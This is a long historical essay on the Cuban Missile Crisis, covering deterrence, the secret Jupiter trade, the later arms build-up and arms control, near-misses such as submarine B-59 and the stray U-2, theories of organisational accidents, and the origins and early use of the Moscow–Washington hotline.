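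Part of the Soviet force that deterred Kennedy did not exist. According to Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, American officials believed the Soviet Union had about 75 intercontinental missiles, far more than it did. Even so, Bernstein estimates that it could have launched about 250 nuclear weapons in a first salvo. Kahan and Long thought a Soviet first strike could have killed tens of millions of Americans.

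But deterrence did not stop Kennedy from acting against the missiles. He imposed a blockade, prepared an air strike that he knew might lead to nuclear war, and had his brother give Dobrynin a deadline. The much larger American arsenal had not stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles, either. Mutual deterrence therefore explains the end of the crisis better than its beginning. D'Ambruoso concedes that nuclear crises have not been as rare as the theory predicted. The short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba are also a problem for the theory, since they could not deter an enemy that did not know about them.

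Kahan and Long offered a way to combine the two readings. They thought that the prospect of nuclear war frightened both governments, and that American superiority made the fear much worse in Moscow. If so, the size of the American arsenal mattered mainly through its effect on Khrushchev, and Kennedy could sincerely feel that it did him little good. Strength and fear would then be compatible explanations of the Soviet retreat. The remaining disagreement is over what a frightened government does next, since it may try to limit the danger or decide never to be the weaker side again.

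### What the Jupiter secret did

The Western public heard mostly about strength. Bernstein writes that only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew about the promise to remove the Jupiters, and that the deal stayed secret for about 25 years. For most of that time, the standard story was that Kennedy had refused a trade, held the alliance together and made Khrushchev back down. Bundy had argued in ExComm that a trade would destroy the allies' faith in American guarantees. In a 1988 book, he admitted that he and his colleagues had misled their successors and allies into believing "that it had been enough to stand firm".

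The secret was less complete than this implies. In his memoir, published in 1969, Robert Kennedy wrote that he had assured Dobrynin the Jupiter missiles would be removed, though he denied any bargain. Kahan and Long, writing in 1972, knew of the assurance and treated it as a gesture to help Khrushchev save face. Rodman also knew of it when he wrote ten years later. People who were already sure that strength had won the crisis could learn of the assurance without changing their minds.

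Several writers blame the story for later mistakes, above all in Vietnam. Leslie Gelb, a former official, argued in 2012 that it had distorted American foreign policy for fifty years by celebrating threats and discouraging realistic compromise. Bernstein notes that Lyndon Johnson, who was Vice President during the crisis, never learned of the trade. As President, Johnson measured himself against Kennedy, and Bernstein wonders whether he would have been more willing to negotiate over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy had made a deal. A report from the United States Institute of Peace describes a similar argument by Eliot Cohen (not the Michael Cohen of the fear model) that hubris among both presidents' aides after the crisis helped lead them into Vietnam.

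Rodman traced the connection between the missile crisis and Vietnam through planning documents. In November 1964 Walt Rostow, head of policy planning at the State Department, recommended sending ground forces and retaliating against North Vietnam with the determination the United States had shown over Cuba. In February 1965 Bundy proposed a bombing campaign that would start small and increase gradually, intended more to influence the enemy than to defeat him. Gradual pressure had been the method in October 1962, and Johnson's officials expected it to work again. The North Vietnamese took the slow escalation as a sign that the Americans did not want to commit fully, and prepared to outlast them.

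Bundy knew about the Jupiters and recommended the bombing anyway, so it is hard to blame the secret itself. The secret may have affected Johnson, but his advisers seem to have been misled by their own success. They had applied pressure in steps, the other side had given way, and they credited their method. Michael Cohen attributes a similar mistake to Khrushchev after Suez.

### Warheads and missiles after the crisis

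Neither arsenal shrank after the crisis. The 1962 figures below are Bernstein's, and the later ones are rounded estimates of total stockpiles, including short-range weapons.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | about 27,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1967 | about 31,000 | about 8,000 |
| 1986 | about 23,000 | about 40,000 |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967 and the Soviet stockpile in 1986. Large negotiated cuts began only at the end of the 1980s, a quarter of a century after the crisis.

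Much of the American build-up had little to do with Cuba. Kahan and Long describe how Kennedy, on taking office in 1961, tripled the rate of building missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, the new land-based missile, partly because he feared a Soviet lead in missiles. When it became clear that no such lead existed, his administration kept the programme as insurance. The fear caused by the Cuban crisis did not stop the build-up.

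The Soviet case is more important, because the Soviet Union had lost the confrontation and had to decide why. In the weeks after the crisis, First Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov negotiated with the American envoy John McCloy over the bombers still in Cuba. According to Rodman, Kuznetsov told him, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again!" Rodman took this as the real Soviet lesson of the crisis, and the growth in Soviet missiles seems to support his view. By Kahan and Long's figures, the Soviet Union had about 200 intercontinental missiles in late 1964, a quarter of the American number. It had 340 in 1966 and 730 in 1967, and by 1968 it was approaching equality in missiles in protected silos.

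One diplomat's remark is not enough evidence for this, however. Khrushchev already wanted to catch up with the United States before the crisis, and this was one of his main reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. Morgan notes that Khrushchev had already reorganised his missile design teams, and that his advisers had told him it would take years to match the United States. Even if the Soviet Union had never sent missiles to Cuba, it would probably have built a large intercontinental force once it had missiles worth building in quantity.

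Khrushchev's behaviour after the crisis also fits badly with a simple story of humiliation followed by rearmament. Kahan and Long write that he sped up deployment of an existing missile and pushed ahead with research on better ones, known in the West as the SS-9 and SS-11. But he still refused the huge and expensive programme that other Soviet leaders wanted. His reluctance to spend more on the armed forces was one reason his successors, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, removed him. They decided on a major expansion in early 1965, and could draw on research he had begun.

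The most likely effect of the crisis was to close off the cheap alternatives to an arms build-up. Khrushchev had tried bluffing about missiles he did not have, and then moving shorter-range missiles closer to their targets. After October 1962 neither would work, and a Soviet leader who wanted equality had to pay for a larger long-range force. Soviet leaders also took the legend of American resolve seriously in one respect. According to Kahan and Long, the outcome confirmed their belief that nuclear strength brings political influence.

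American officials misread the result. In April 1965, within months of the Soviet decision to expand, McNamara said in an interview that Soviet leaders had "decided that they have lost the quantitative race". The United States stopped increasing its number of missile launchers in the mid-1960s, but this is weak evidence of restraint. McNamara's department was confident that the Soviet Union would not catch up, and in 1965 it also decided to buy missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets, so the number of warheads kept rising.

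### Why strategic limits took until 1972

Buchleiter's *Crises as Catalysts* (2022) gives a more hopeful account of the decade after the crisis, describing a run of agreements from the hotline and the test ban to the first strategic arms treaty. He argues that coming so close to war jolted Kennedy and Khrushchev into restarting negotiations. This is plausible for the agreements of 1963 but much less convincing for the strategic arms agreements, which came almost ten years after the crisis, when both men had long been out of power.

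Arms talks started late mainly because a freeze in the 1960s would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. Kahan and Long report that American officials became interested in talks in the late 1960s, as the competition grew more expensive and more dangerous. Moscow refused to begin until it had reached parity, and it wanted equality in the number of missiles, which everyone could count, as well as in their capabilities. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks further, and they opened in November 1969.

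By that time the two sides had missed their best chances for strict limits. The agreements of May 1972 severely restricted missile defences, but Kahan and Long thought they placed only minimal constraints on offensive weapons. Each side could keep the missiles it had and finish those it was building. The agreements did not cover bombers or medium-range missiles, and both countries could go on adding warheads to each missile.

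Kahan and Long believed that Khrushchev turned to diplomacy after the crisis partly because he sincerely wanted to reduce the risk of war, and partly to gain time for his own missile programme while slowing the American ones. Fear may have made it easier to agree on testing and communications in 1963, but limits on the central strategic weapons had to wait until neither side expected to lose by them.

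### Caution in later confrontations

Crisis restraint has a much better record. In his June 1963 speech at American University, Kennedy said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and nuclear war. For the rest of the Cold War, neither government put the other in quite that position again. Kahan and Long, looking back after ten years, saw this as a more important result of the crisis than the test ban. The two countries fought for or armed opposite sides in Vietnam and elsewhere, but avoided a direct confrontation on the scale of 1962.

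After 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to another crisis like Cuba in the Middle East in October 1973. Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army after a ceasefire, and on 24 October Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. That night President Nixon's senior advisers raised the alert level of American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, one step below the Strategic Air Command's level in 1962. The Soviet Union did not send troops. The next day both governments supported a United Nations force without American or Soviet soldiers, and the United States pressed Israel to let supplies through to the Egyptians.

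Nixon's advisers were hardly cautious in using a nuclear alert as a signal only eleven years after a crisis that had supposedly taught both sides how dangerous such signals were. But both governments immediately sought a settlement, and the most dangerous phase lasted about a day. Brezhnev may never have intended to send troops, in which case there was less danger to begin with.

Preble and Ruiz note that advocates of nuclear superiority also claim 1973 as a success. It is a weaker case for them than Cuba. By then the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though fewer warheads on them, and could certainly have destroyed American society in retaliation. If Brezhnev held back because of nuclear weapons, ordinary fear of retaliation is enough to explain his restraint. The American response in 1973 also undermines the claim that parity would make Washington too cautious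 to escalate.

None of this proves that the memory of October 1962 produced the caution. By 1973 each side could destroy the other, and Waltz would expect leaders in that position to be careful whatever they remembered. D'Ambruoso thinks both explanations are partly true. In his view, nuclear weapons keep crises within bounds and frightening crises teach rivals to accommodate each other, but new leaders sometimes have to relearn the lesson.

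### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. No negotiated limit now applies to the two largest arsenals. Since 1972, this had happened only in gaps between agreements, when both sides continued to observe the agreed limits.

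The argument over nuclear superiority has revived, and it now involves China as well as Russia. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States needed a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both, to deal with the two countries together. Preble and Ruiz, who oppose such changes, put the cost of the current American modernisation programme at $1.7 trillion and rising. They argue that the programme, together with the planned "Golden Dome" missile defence system, is consistent with an attempt to regain superiority. Supporters of a larger force answer that an arsenal designed to deter one major rival may not deter two.

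Restraint on testing has lasted longer, but it too is weaker than it was. The Soviet Union stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1990 and the United States in 1992. A 1996 treaty would ban all such tests, including the underground ones that the 1963 test ban allowed, but it has never come into force. The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions.

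## The view that luck prevented war

Fear and strength can explain the peaceful end of the crisis only if Kennedy and Khrushchev largely controlled what happened. Supporters of the luck view doubt that they did. They accept that neither leader wanted war, but point to several moments when a submarine captain, a lost pilot or a faulty warning might have started one. The historian Martin Sherwin (2020), in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, credits the leaders with wanting peace and Kennedy with rejecting the Joint Chiefs' advice to attack. He adds that avoiding war also took luck, or "plain dumb luck", as former Secretary of State Dean Acheson put it.

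Luck here means that the outcome depended on things the two leaders had not chosen and often did not know about. Several subordinates still deserve credit for making good decisions under pressure. But if the luck view is right, the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that the leaders' methods were safe, because other leaders could make the same decisions in another crisis and end up at war.

### The submarine B-59

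On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay, in the Arctic, for Cuba. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. By 27 October American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this signalling procedure. A collection of documents from the National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on board the submarines.

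B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries had run down. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be sailing with him. According to Arkhipov, American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells past the submarine, while destroyers cut across its path.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave the fullest account of what followed. He said in 2012 that Savitsky thought the war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

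The Americans did not know this at the time. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962 for their superiors in Moscow, and it stayed secret until 1995, when a Russian journalist published an account based on interviews with B-59's radio intercept officer, Vadim Orlov. It became widely known only after a conference in Havana in 2002.

Historians still have poor evidence for the most important minutes. The National Security Archive points out that neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov spoke about it publicly only once, in 1997, when he resented the publicity and avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo, but he said that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived by instinct and then assumed he was at war. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons*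 (2010) gives the popular version, in which three officers voted on whether to fire while depth charges forced the submarine up. Ketov's account includes no vote and places the danger after the submarine had surfaced.

### The U-2 over Siberia

Earlier the same day, an American spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. Captain Charles Maultsby had taken off from Alaska at midnight local time and headed for the North Pole to collect air samples, which the United States used to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. Nobody had thought to cancel these flights during the crisis. The northern lights kept Maultsby from navigating by the stars, and at about noon in Washington he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, in the far east of Siberia.

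Soviet fighters took off from two bases to intercept Maultsby. The Americans sent up two fighters armed with nuclear warheads to bring him home. The Strategic Air Command could follow the chase by listening to Soviet air defence communications, but it kept that ability secret even from its own pilots. Navigators told Maultsby to turn until he could see Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel and glided for nearly an hour before landing in western Alaska.

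McNamara learned that the plane was missing at 1.41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace, and phoned Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby's commander had not known about the flight until headquarters rang to ask what the plane was doing over Russia.

Both leaders knew of this incident almost at once, unlike the near-use of B-59's torpedo. In his letter of 28 October Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have thought the plane was carrying nuclear bombs and might then have taken "a fateful step". Kennedy's officials said as little as they could about the flight in public. The Washington Post reporter Michael Dobbs later found maps of the route in American archives, and the National Security Archive (2008) published them with his reconstruction. The Air Force had still not released its investigation by then, and its official history of Maultsby's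 unit called the flight "100 per cent successful".

The main uncertainty is how the Soviets interpreted the intrusion as it happened. Some writers credit the Soviet pilots with holding their fire, but Dobbs writes that they tried to shoot Maultsby down and could not. By his account, Maultsby survived more because of the U-2's performance than because of Soviet caution.

### The warheads nobody in Washington knew about

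Besides the missiles that Kennedy wanted out of Cuba, the Soviet Union had 98 tactical nuclear warheads on the island, meant for use against an invading force, according to a National Security Archive (2013) collection of Soviet military documents. Eighty were for short-range cruise missiles, twelve for Luna battlefield rockets and six for IL-28 bombers.

American intelligence found none of these warheads. Photographs showed a Luna launcher by 25 October, but planners discounted the possibility that it had nuclear ammunition. Analysts mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal defence weapon. Soviet forces could have used those missiles to destroy the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

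General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, revealed the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in January 1992. McNamara, who was there, was shocked. In October 1962 he had not known about the tactical weapons, but according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*, he had already worried that a panicky Soviet second lieutenant might launch a missile without authority.

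Historians still disagree about who could have ordered their use. As far as anyone knows, the long-range missiles needed codes from Moscow, but local commanders could physically fire the tactical weapons. A draft order of 8 September 1962 would have permitted them to do so if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, but Gribkov and other veterans said he had given the same permission orally.

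On 27 October Moscow categorically forbade any use of tactical nuclear weapons without its orders. The National Security Archive infers from this that commanders had believed they had permission, and concludes that they would almost certainly have fired the weapons at a landing force. The documents do not justify that much confidence, because the last order the commanders had was not to fire. But they might have disobeyed it. Khrushchev had also forbidden his forces to shoot at U-2s, yet a general in Cuba had just approved the attack that killed Major Anderson.

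The danger continued after the public crisis ended. In early November the Soviet leadership still planned to leave the tactical warheads in Cuba. Mikoyan, who was there to placate Castro, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons, but he changed his mind as Castro became harder to control. Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told his envoy at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them.

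On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had probably made up, prohibited giving nuclear weapons to other countries. Castro pleaded to keep the warheads, saying that the Americans did not know about them and that he could hide them in caves. The warheads left on 1 December, eleven days after Kennedy had lifted the quarantine because he was satisfied about the missiles and bombers.

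### False alarms

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to show how often American warning and alert systems went wrong during the crisis. On 25 October a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and fired. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an air base in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to their aircraft believing that war might have begun. An official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

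The next day, the Air Force launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in a test scheduled before the crisis. By then, crews had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. No one seems to have considered how the launch would look to the Soviet Union.

The worst false alarm came on the morning of 28 October. Radar operators watching for missiles from Cuba picked up a satellite while someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack. They reported a missile on its way to Florida. Air defence headquarters realised the warning was false only when there was no explosion.

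Few people besides those on duty and their commanders knew of these incidents at the time, and the public learned the details decades later. Accounts still differ on some points, as the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation warns in its list of nuclear mishaps. The list's author assumes the Soviet side had as many, but nobody can check this without comparable Soviet records.

It is also unclear how close any of these alarms came to causing a war. The pilots in Wisconsin never left the ground. On 28 October the operators mistakenly reported an attack, but nobody retaliated. The danger would have been greater if several alarms had come at the same time, or if one had come just after a real nuclear explosion at sea.

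### Two theories of accidents

Sagan used these incidents to compare two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. High reliability theorists hold that good design and management can prevent serious accidents, and their usual example is the American aircraft carrier. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions the theory relies on. Leaders must put safety first, backup systems must cover one another's failures, and people close to a problem must have the authority to act. The organisation also needs a strong safety culture and constant training, and it must learn from accidents and near-misses.

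According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, serious accidents are rare but unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. The radar warning of 28 October is a good example of complexity, since neither the satellite nor the test tape would have caused much trouble alone. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding new ways to fail, as with the Duluth alarm, which existed to protect the warning system from sabotage.

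The absence of an accidental nuclear war is only weak evidence for high reliability theory, because Perrow's theory also predicts that such an accident would be rare. Sagan therefore looked at near-misses. He thought American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had almost everything high reliability theorists ask for, including ample money, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. If these forces still had many dangerous failures that nobody had anticipated, other organisations could hardly expect to do better.

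One can also read the same record as proof that the safeguards worked, since someone caught every failure in time. Sagan's answer depends on how people caught each failure. A safeguard that works as designed is evidence of reliability. An official driving onto a runway, or a senior officer who happened to be on the right submarine, is much weaker evidence. The false missile warning falls in between, because waiting for confirmation of an explosion was a sensible check but worked only because there was time to wait.

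Sagan's argument about learning is stronger. High reliability theorists expect organisations to study their near-misses, but the Air Force called Maultsby's flight a complete success and the Soviet submarine commanders did not report what had happened on B-59. In both cases the people with the best information had reasons to hide it. The leaders therefore could not have judged the danger accurately from what they were told, though neither this evidence nor a count of near-misses gives a probability of war in 1962.

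In *On the Brink*, a review of a book on nuclear accidents for The American Scholar, Sagan doubted that fallible people in imperfect organisations could create an infallible arsenal that was "always available for use on a moment's notice". Governments make that problem harder in a crisis by raising alert levels, as the United States did in October 1962.

### Luck and official memory

For a long time Americans remembered the crisis mainly as a triumph of management. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had worked in Kennedy's White House, called Kennedy's handling of it "brilliantly controlled" and "matchlessly calibrated". Blight argues in *James Blight on the Cuban Missile Crisis* that between 1962 and 1986 many people came to see it as less dangerous than it had been. But according to the National Security Archive (2024), McNamara rejected the idea of crisis management during a research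 project in the 1980s, before he had heard about the tactical warheads.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2017) argues that leaving luck out of such memories is dangerous. Officials who credit a good outcome entirely to skill or deterrence conclude that nuclear crises are controllable, so they have less reason to avoid the next one. He focused on France, where he found this overconfidence especially acute. He also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. This fits Cohen's claim that knowing about the weapons is not enough, although Pelopidas is more worried about governments that never felt the fear or have since forgotten it.

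It is harder to show that this kind of overconfidence has caused leaders to take particular risks. The best American example is the gradual bombing of North Vietnam, but Johnson's advisers were choosing among bad options and might have tried it even without the memory of Cuba. Historians no longer leave luck out of their accounts of the crisis. Morgan says they now see it as a "dangerous draw" reached through miscalculation, late compromise and good luck.

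### Whether the danger is overstated

John Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, rejects the view that luck prevented war. Mueller argues that serious people have predicted nuclear disaster since the 1940s and have always been wrong. In 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated," Mueller writes, and he believes the latter. In his view, the Soviet Union never seriously considered attacking the West, and the Second World War was enough to deter both sides from fighting another.

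The lawyer Theodore Voorhees makes a similar argument about Kennedy and Khrushchev. In a book reviewed by History News Network, he argues that much of their rhetoric was posturing and that neither intended to start a nuclear war. His evidence includes a standoff in Berlin in October 1961, when about sixty Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie and the two leaders arranged a withdrawal within hours. Even Dobbs, who stresses how little the two leaders controlled, told WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end of the missile crisis they were "pretty much on the same side".

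This is a good reply to anyone who thinks either leader was about to order an attack. Soviet evidence supports it, particularly Khrushchev's early decision to retreat. Allison writes that nothing historians have found since makes war look less likely than Kennedy estimated. But Khrushchev's decision surely does make war look less likely, at least a war that he would have started on purpose.

This argument is a weaker reply to Sagan, because the dangers he describes did not require either leader to want war. A submarine captain such as Savitsky could panic regardless of what Khrushchev wanted. Mueller's supporters can answer that determined leaders can keep an accident from leading to war. Kennedy did so after Anderson's death. But a nuclear torpedo could have destroyed an American warship and its whole crew. That would have put Kennedy under far more pressure to respond than the loss of one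 pilot did, and nobody knows whether he could have held back.

In *How Dangerous*, Francis Gavin (2020) takes a position between the two. He thinks American fears about the spread of nuclear weapons are out of proportion to the threat, but he counts the missile crisis as a real danger of thermonuclear war, and arguably the last one. He also thinks nobody really knows why such a war has never happened. That seems right, because we can't tell from the long peace alone whether the risk was low or we were lucky.

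### What the hidden dangers could not have caused

Most of the worst facts about October 1962 became known between 1992 and 2002. They have changed how historians judge the crisis, but they cannot explain why Kennedy wanted a hotline and a test ban in 1963, because he did not know about the tactical warheads or what had happened on B-59. Khrushchev did know about the warheads, and his order of 27 October suggests that they worried him. But he probably never heard about Savitsky's order, because the submarine commanders kept silent.

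How much the leaders feared war is therefore a separate question from how much danger they were in. Even if Mueller is right that war was unlikely, fear could still have led to the agreements, because both men believed that war was close. And if Sagan is right that the danger was even greater than they thought, they could not have drawn lessons from the part they never learned about.

Maultsby's flight was different because the people in charge found out in time to react. That afternoon McNamara recalled a second U-2 already on its way to the Pole, cancelled all the air-sampling flights and ordered an investigation.

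## How the crisis led to the Moscow–Washington hotline

The hotline has the clearest connection to the crisis of all the agreements that followed October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev had waited hours for each other's letters while their forces prepared for war, and eight months later their representatives agreed on a faster way to send messages. But both governments had already proposed better communications between leaders before the crisis, at a disarmament conference in Geneva earlier in 1962.

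### Proposals before the crisis

In 1954 the Soviet Union was the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, according to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline. A conference of experts on the subject in Geneva in 1958 ended without conclusive results.

By then, according to Today I Found Out's *Did the U.S. President Ever Actually Have a ‘Big Red Phone’* (2022), those who wanted a direct line between the two capitals included the Harvard strategist Thomas Schelling, the State Department's head of policy planning, Gerard Smith, and the Soviet government. Schelling gave some of the credit to *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel about an accidental nuclear war, as 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* recounts. The magazine editor Jess Gorkin pestered Kennedy and Richard Nixon about the idea during the 1960 election campaign,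 and Khrushchev during a visit to the United States. Officials in both countries objected, and some of the Americans thought a direct line would encourage too much cooperation with an enemy.

On 18 April 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva a draft treaty that called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. On 16 July the Soviet Union added a similar measure to its own draft, along with advance notice of large troop movements.

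Three months before the crisis, the two governments agreed in principle on a communications measure. But both had made it part of a proposed treaty on general and complete disarmament that they had little chance of concluding, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its programme. Kennedy was in no hurry either. A week after the Soviet amendment, a reporter asked him whether he was making progress on an emergency telephone line to Khrushchev. Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1962) that he was not, because communications were not the problem: "We understand each other, but we differ."

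### Why one letter took half a day

Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October shows how slow the existing arrangements were. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4.43 in the afternoon, which was 9.43 in the morning in Washington. The embassy translated it and cabled the English text at 7 p.m. Moscow time, according to the telegram's heading. A note on another copy of the letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records that the State Department passed it to the White House at 9.15 that evening, Washington time. Delivery had taken about eleven and a half hours, of which translation at the embassy took little more than two.

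Most of the delay therefore came after the translation. Diplomatic messages went over ordinary commercial channels, and staff had to encode, transmit, decode and deliver them, according to a 1963 New York Times report reprinted by Dead Presidents Daily (2007). In Washington, the Soviet ambassador relied on a bicycle courier to carry his coded cables to the Western Union telegraph office. Other messages were quicker than Khrushchev's letter, but Time magazine reported the following April that some exchanges had still taken as long as seven hours.

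Both leaders avoided the delays by publishing their letters. Kennedy gave his offer of 27 October to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy. Khrushchev broadcast his reply by radio the next day, which saved the hours a coded cable would have taken, and Kennedy replied to the "broadcast message" before he had the official text. Because anyone could hear a broadcast, Khrushchev had to put the secret part of the deal in a separate letter.

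A direct link would have solved only some of the problems of that week. Khrushchev could have quickly told Kennedy that he had not ordered the attack on Anderson's U-2, and Kennedy could have explained that Maultsby was lost. Kennedy could also have asked which of Khrushchev's two offers still stood. But the offers were confusing because Khrushchev had changed his terms, and faster communication would not have prevented that. Nor would it have helped with B-59, because neither leader knew what was happening aboard the submarine.

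### From the working paper to the first message

On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the Geneva conference a working paper on reducing the risk of war from "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". It proposed several measures, including a communications link between major capitals. Most of this had appeared in the April draft. The important change was that governments could now adopt any of the measures separately, without waiting for general disarmament.

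The paper argued that governments in a crisis easily mistake accidents and unauthorised acts for deliberate ones, and that such mistakes "may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". It recommended reserving the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, but said there was no need to list every situation in advance.

The Soviet Union accepted the hotline on 5 April 1963. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. Miller relies on the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. The two delegations signed the memorandum on 20 June, and the hotline went into service on 30 August. Miller calls the memorandum the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries.

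The crisis changed the American position. In July 1962 Kennedy had said that communications were not the problem. In his American University speech in June 1963, he recommended a direct line to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions", all of which he had experienced during the crisis.

The evidence about Soviet motives is weaker, because Willrich was reporting what Americans inferred. Khrushchev may have wanted an easy agreement while harder negotiations were stuck. Still, his government refused in July to separate the hotline from general disarmament, then agreed to separate them nine months later. The crisis was the most obvious event in between.

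Even without the crisis, the two governments would probably have set up a link eventually. It cost little, both had already endorsed the principle, and Moscow agreed to similar links with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967 without coming close to war with either. Those later agreements had the American one as a model, so they are not independent evidence that a link would have been set up without the crisis. But the crisis probably brought the hotline forward by some years and gave both governments a reason to negotiate it separately from a treaty that had no chance of being agreed.

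### How the link worked

The link used teletype machines, which print at one end what an operator types at the other. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments decided against a telephone because leaders would have depended too much on rapid interpretation, while written messages gave them time to read and think. *Time* reported that Kennedy also worried that a few heated words over the telephone might lead to war.

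The American terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre, not the White House. The memorandum's annex specified two circuits:

- The main one was a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.
- The second was a radio link through Tangier, in Morocco. Operators used it to coordinate their work, and could switch messages to it if the cable failed.

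Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. The sender therefore didn't have to rely on its own hurried translation, and the recipient's experts could read the original words. This arrangement also meant that each terminal needed teleprinters for the other country's alphabet, so the governments exchanged four sets free of charge.

The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding machines. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* identifies the method as one-time tape. The machine combined each message with random characters on a paper tape. As long as operators kept the tapes secret and never reused them, only someone with an identical tape could recover the text. Neither government had to show the other any of its own secret ciphers. Each country made the tapes for the messages it sent and gave copies to the other's embassy.

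According to Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*, operators tested the line every hour with harmless texts, and the Americans reportedly favoured literary passages. Each government also promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. But Taylor and Bean (2022) point out in *Close Calls* that the agreement neither required the two sides to use the link nor set detailed rules for using it. The hotline cut transmission time from hours to minutes, but the speed of any settlement still depended on the two leaders.

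### The hotline in three wars

Washington first used the hotline officially after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The two governments first used it in a military crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. The Soviet Union backed the Arab states and the United States backed Israel, and each worried that the war might draw it into a fight with the other.

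The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, began the exchange by urging President Johnson to help end the fighting. The two sides sent twenty messages. Johnson used some of them to explain that American naval movements in the Mediterranean were not a threat to the Soviet Union, a misunderstanding of the kind the link was meant to prevent. He also assured Kosygin that he was trying to restrain Israel.

On 10 June, Kosygin complained that Johnson's account of Israeli operations in Syria was untrue. If the fighting did not stop within hours, he wrote, the Soviet Union might take military action, which could bring the two countries "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look tough and ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed that day, at least partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

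The 1967 exchange is the best evidence both for and against the hotline. Johnson's explanation of the fleet movements probably prevented a misunderstanding. But Kosygin's last threat reached Johnson faster than it would have through an embassy, and he responded by moving warships. Miller concludes that the link made the crisis worse at that moment. That judgment may be too harsh, because Kosygin could have made the same threat through his ambassador or in public, and a public threat would have been harder to withdraw.

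In 1971 the White House used the hotline mainly to apply pressure. During the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a message warning Moscow, which was backing India, that time was short if it wanted to avoid "consequences neither of us want". Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that they had sent it "to keep up the pressure". There was no misunderstanding to clear up, and Kissinger seems to have chosen the hotline because it made the message look more serious.

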